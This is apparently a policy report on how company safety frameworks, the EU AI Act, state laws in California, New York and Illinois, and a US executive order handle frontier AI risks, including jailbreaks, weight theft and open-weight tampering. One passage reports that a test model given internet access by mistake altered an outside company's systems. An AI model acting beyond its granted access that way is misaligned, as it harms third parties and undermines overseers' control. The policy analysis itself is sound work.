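A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses the tests, the acceptable level of risk and how much to publish. Anthropic could change its threshold for new biological weapons in August because it had set the threshold itself. A public commitment makes such a change easier to notice, and a law can penalize breaking the commitment. A few rules go further and require adequate safeguards whatever the company has promised.

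### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish *safety frameworks*, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. A framework explains how a company looks for catastrophic risks, which model abilities would trigger stronger protection, and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Six other companies, including Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one.

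The team, from SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 25% for covering it in little detail, and 50% for covering it decently but with important gaps. The team gave lower scores for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm promises. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores.

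Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what a mature industry would do. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The results for deployment measures, which here include refusal training as well as filters and monitoring, were no better:

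| What a framework should contain | Best score | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what the safeguards must achieve | 75% | OpenAI |
| A number for that target, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate | 10% | No company scored higher |
| Precise measures for each level of danger | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 |
| Proof that the measures meet the target | 25% | Six companies |
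| Outside checks of that proof | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |

The missing numbers matter most. A company that has never said how often its safeguards may fail can call almost any result good enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to consider their competitors' behaviour. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them. These policies have the same weakness as judging a model by its marginal risk, because the least careful developer can lead others to lower their safeguards.

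The scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. Its draft framework had also included specific danger thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds in hacking tests. By contrast, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was far more specific about its filters than the framework SaferAI had graded. Anthropic replaced that framework the same month.

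Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored 40% on deployment measures in SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks. Yet in July 2026, FAR.AI found Google's model far easier to jailbreak than the other two companies' models. A framework's grade is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ratings.

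On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a later promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had scored zero on internal audit, so the accord would fill a gap if the companies followed it.

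Nobody can make the companies follow the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standard they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

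### Four laws and an executive order

| Instrument | Legal force | Start | What it covers | Outside testing or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer must evaluate and attack its own model |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | August 2025 | Companies that sign it | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
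| California's SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | The developer describes how it uses outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Start of 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
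| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Framework ready in August 2026 | Models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | Government access for up to 30 days |

California's law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of the developer's model weights and its use of outside assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them.

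The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

California lets each company decide what its framework says. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the content. Vague promises can therefore be legally safer than specific ones. Suppose one company promises that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, and a competitor promises "appropriate safeguards". If 2% of attempts succeed against the first company, it has broken its framework and therefore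 the law. The competitor might let 20% succeed without clearly breaking its own framework.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

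New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could use that power to ask for more specific frameworks without a new law. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office can accept federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting.

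Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could make up for some of the weakness in the other two laws, because an auditor can look for failures the company doesn't know about. Their value will depend on whether auditors can inspect the company's systems or only its documents.

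The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires developers to reduce the risk itself. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains how to do this and sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on its severity. Companies that don't sign the Code must still show that they comply with the Act.

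European fines are also much larger, reaching up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, while a single California fine would be at most $1 million. A company that cared only about money could treat the California fine as a minor expense, though it might still fear the publicity. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

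### The American order that is voluntary on paper

Under the US order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the government helps choose, receive it. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

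The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and concludes that companies now need approval in practice. This seems right, at least for companies the government can reach with export controls, because Anthropic's experience showed the others what might happen if they refused.

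A secret approval process is also open to abuse. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that by October the administration had still not published the framework it finalised in August. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

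The order's one measure aimed at misusers themselves directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution might deter an American fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter a state-backed team abroad.

### What the California law does not count

Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which criminals direct a jailbroken model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if they steal more than $1 billion.

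The list of reportable incidents is narrower still. A developer has to report unauthorised access to its weights, including theft, only if it leads to death or injury. By then, the thieves may have had the model for months. Developers don't have to report a universal jailbreak on its own, so the law would not have required Anthropic to tell California about Amazon's finding.

The law would probably not have exposed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms either. Giving outsiders a model mainly to help develop it does not count as deployment, so the developer's public reports need not cover such access. Anthropic must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but it could not have reported a gap it did not know about. The gap also led to no known harm that would have triggered an incident report.

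California's definition of risk is stricter than the companies' own policies. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that GLM-5.3 gives the same ones, and the law's standard doesn't fall each time a competitor publishes a model with weaker safeguards.

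The size threshold is a bigger problem. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world. If Kaplan counted every stage of training, as the law does, the law did not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for those models. It published them anyway, but another company could choose not to.

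Training methods keep improving, so any fixed number of operations will cover a smaller share of dangerous models over time. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, suggests a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and later measuring abilities directly. Measuring abilities would be better, although a developer might not know until after training whether the law applied to its model.

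### How the rules deal with six failures

"Can prevent" in this table means that the instrument makes the failure less likely if companies comply. No instrument in the table rules a failure out. The entries for the state laws are based mostly on the text of California's law, which New York's closely resembles.

| Failure | Company frameworks | EU Act and Code | State laws | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
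| Bypass found after launch | Can prevent some through testing | Can prevent some, and punish inadequate safeguards | Reveal it only after severe harm, and punish a broken framework | Can prevent some hacking bypasses if testers find them first |
| Evasion of bans | Can reveal it through monitoring | Largely leave it alone | Leave it alone | Punishes hackers who get caught |
| Tampering with open weights | Leave it alone after release | Can prevent publication, but leave most tamperers alone | Reveal the developer's risk assessment, but leave most tamperers alone | Leaves it alone |
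| Foreign developer | Leave it alone unless it joins | Can punish anyone who offers a covered model in the EU | Can apply, but are hard to enforce abroad | Leaves it alone unless it volunteers |
| Theft of weights | Can prevent some through better security | Can prevent some by requiring security | Reveal security practices, but thefts only after injury | Leaves it alone |
| Risky internal use | Can prevent some where they cover it | Might reveal it, but coverage is unclear | Reveal the company's own assessment to the state | Largely leaves it alone |

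From 2028, Illinois's audits may reveal problems in several of these rows, especially internal use and weak security.

Ban evasion gets the least attention. The laws mainly cover what developers build and disclose, while resellers and people using false identities are a matter of fraud and policing. A developer can meet its legal duties in California and still face a group that quickly replaces thousands of banned accounts.

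Companies start using models internally before most outside checks take place. Delaney and colleagues note that people inside Anthropic had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The US order did not exist yet, but if it had, its full 30-day window before release to partners would still have opened 12 days after internal use began. A dishonest employee, or a thief controlling an employee's account, could have used the model before the government began testing it.

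### Do the rules apply to open weights?

California's law defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so a large developer must publish the same risk summaries whether it sells access or gives away the weights. The law does not forbid releasing the weights of a dangerous model, so a developer whose framework set no firm limit could assess the risk, disclose it and release them anyway.

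The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers must mitigate that risk, and this duty is hard to reconcile with an open release if the main safeguards are refusals that anyone can remove. If the Commission enforced the duty strictly, a developer might have to filter the training data or keep the weights private. A recall order would stop official downloads but leave existing copies working.

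People who modify models mostly fall outside both laws. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations themselves. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws still apply to someone who uses the modified model to commit a crime.

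White House officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt from testing under the June order, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the exemption. It therefore covers the models for which testing before release would be most useful, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

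MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a test of version 1.1, a closed model, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access, and it altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan should not exempt version 1.2 from the same testing, and that the government should ban open models that fail.

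MacCarthy argues that a ban on downloads would push dangerous models onto illegal sites, where ordinary users rarely go. Most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, he says, and American law can reach both. The number of applications grew after altered models became easier to install, which suggests that he is right that convenience affects use. Critics usually object that a ban would stop only honest companies, since weights spread around the world within minutes. A ban would do little against a state programme or a skilled criminal, because either needs only one copy.

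His comparison with closed models is weaker. He argues that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. But distillation produces a different and usually less capable model, and a company that offers fine-tuning can keep its filters running. Someone who tampers with a downloaded model keeps most of its abilities and faces no filters.

Pre-release testing of open models would still be worthwhile without a ban. It could identify a model that needed better data filtering, or warn defenders about the flaws the model could find. For this to work, testers would have to tamper with the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

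A country's rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers that have no office, staff or sales there. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety tests, and using that condition in talks with China. This could influence a company that wants American customers, but it would have less effect on one that gives its model away and earns its money in China.

### What a rule can force, and what it cannot

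Disclosure is the easiest thing for a law to require. A law can make companies publish results they would prefer to keep private and protect employees who contradict them. Outsiders can then compare companies' safeguards. Disclosure would help more if companies had to publish the same measurements, such as how many expert hours it took to find a universal jailbreak and how much harmless traffic the filters blocked.

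Governments can also pay for better tests. In June, Anthropic proposed a common fund for evaluators, so that none depends on the company it reviews. It also suggested that an agency rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. This would stop companies from choosing the most lenient reviewer, a problem the White House accord does not solve. American and British government testers have already found serious weaknesses that companies had missed, so government testing can improve safeguards as well as measure them.

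A common minimum standard is harder to write, because no law can make engineers produce a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. A law that banned models with universal jailbreaks would have banned every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025. A more realistic rule would require a service to withstand a set number of hours of attack by skilled testers, and would make companies delay the release of any model that failed. This could stop a company from releasing a fragile model just because a competitor has released one.

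The number of hours would need frequent changes because the best safeguards have improved so quickly. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an exaggeration, since a duty to report stolen weights would stay useful for much longer, but his objection does apply to detailed technical limits. A legislature could therefore set the goal and let an agency update the test.

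A halt is the most powerful tool, and it works best on hosted models. The Fable 5 order ended all public access to a model within hours. An equally fast order against an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published. Afterwards, a government can remove official downloads, press hosting companies to drop the model and prosecute people who misuse it, but it can't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

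### Who should be able to stop a model?

Under Anthropic's June proposals, an agency could act against a developer that failed to publish required reports, or whose evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or lacked time or access. The agency could also act if an assessment found that the model posed a significant catastrophic risk even with its safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

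The proposals also include options for limiting the agency's power, such as requiring it to go to court, act only on the listed grounds, and treat equally capable models alike. A court could allow temporary measures in an emergency. Rules like these would have made the Fable 5 dispute easier to resolve, because the government would have had to present its evidence to someone other than Anthropic.

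In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

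The word "imminent" matters because a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen over nine months might pose a significant risk but not an imminent one. A court could then find it hard to act before someone had started. Anthropic's June proposals had included the broader ground. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, which Anthropic had opposed in June unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strictest proposals. Anthropic responded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

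Amodei asked for more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

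According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Large companies do have something to gain. When OpenAI asked for compulsory pre-release testing in June, The Decoder observed in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that such tests would favour well-funded firms and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

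Anthropic's June plan partly answers this charge. It would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so most start-ups would be exempt. Its fines would grow with revenue and fall most heavily on companies like Anthropic. Large open-weight developers have better reason to worry, because they cannot fix a failed test by adding a new filter, as a closed company can.

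The safety advocates have the opposite fear, that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them. The leaked bill supports this fear more than Sacks's, because the company that wrote it would have been among the first the government might want to stop. Both fears are reasons for Congress to write the rules itself, let someone other than the developers choose the evaluators, and let courts review any order to block a model.

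Countries have agreed on even less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could help a company spot a group that has moved to its service after being banned from another.

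The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, such as a test result above which nobody would publish a model's weights. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, so even a strict limit would not have bound China, where developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models.
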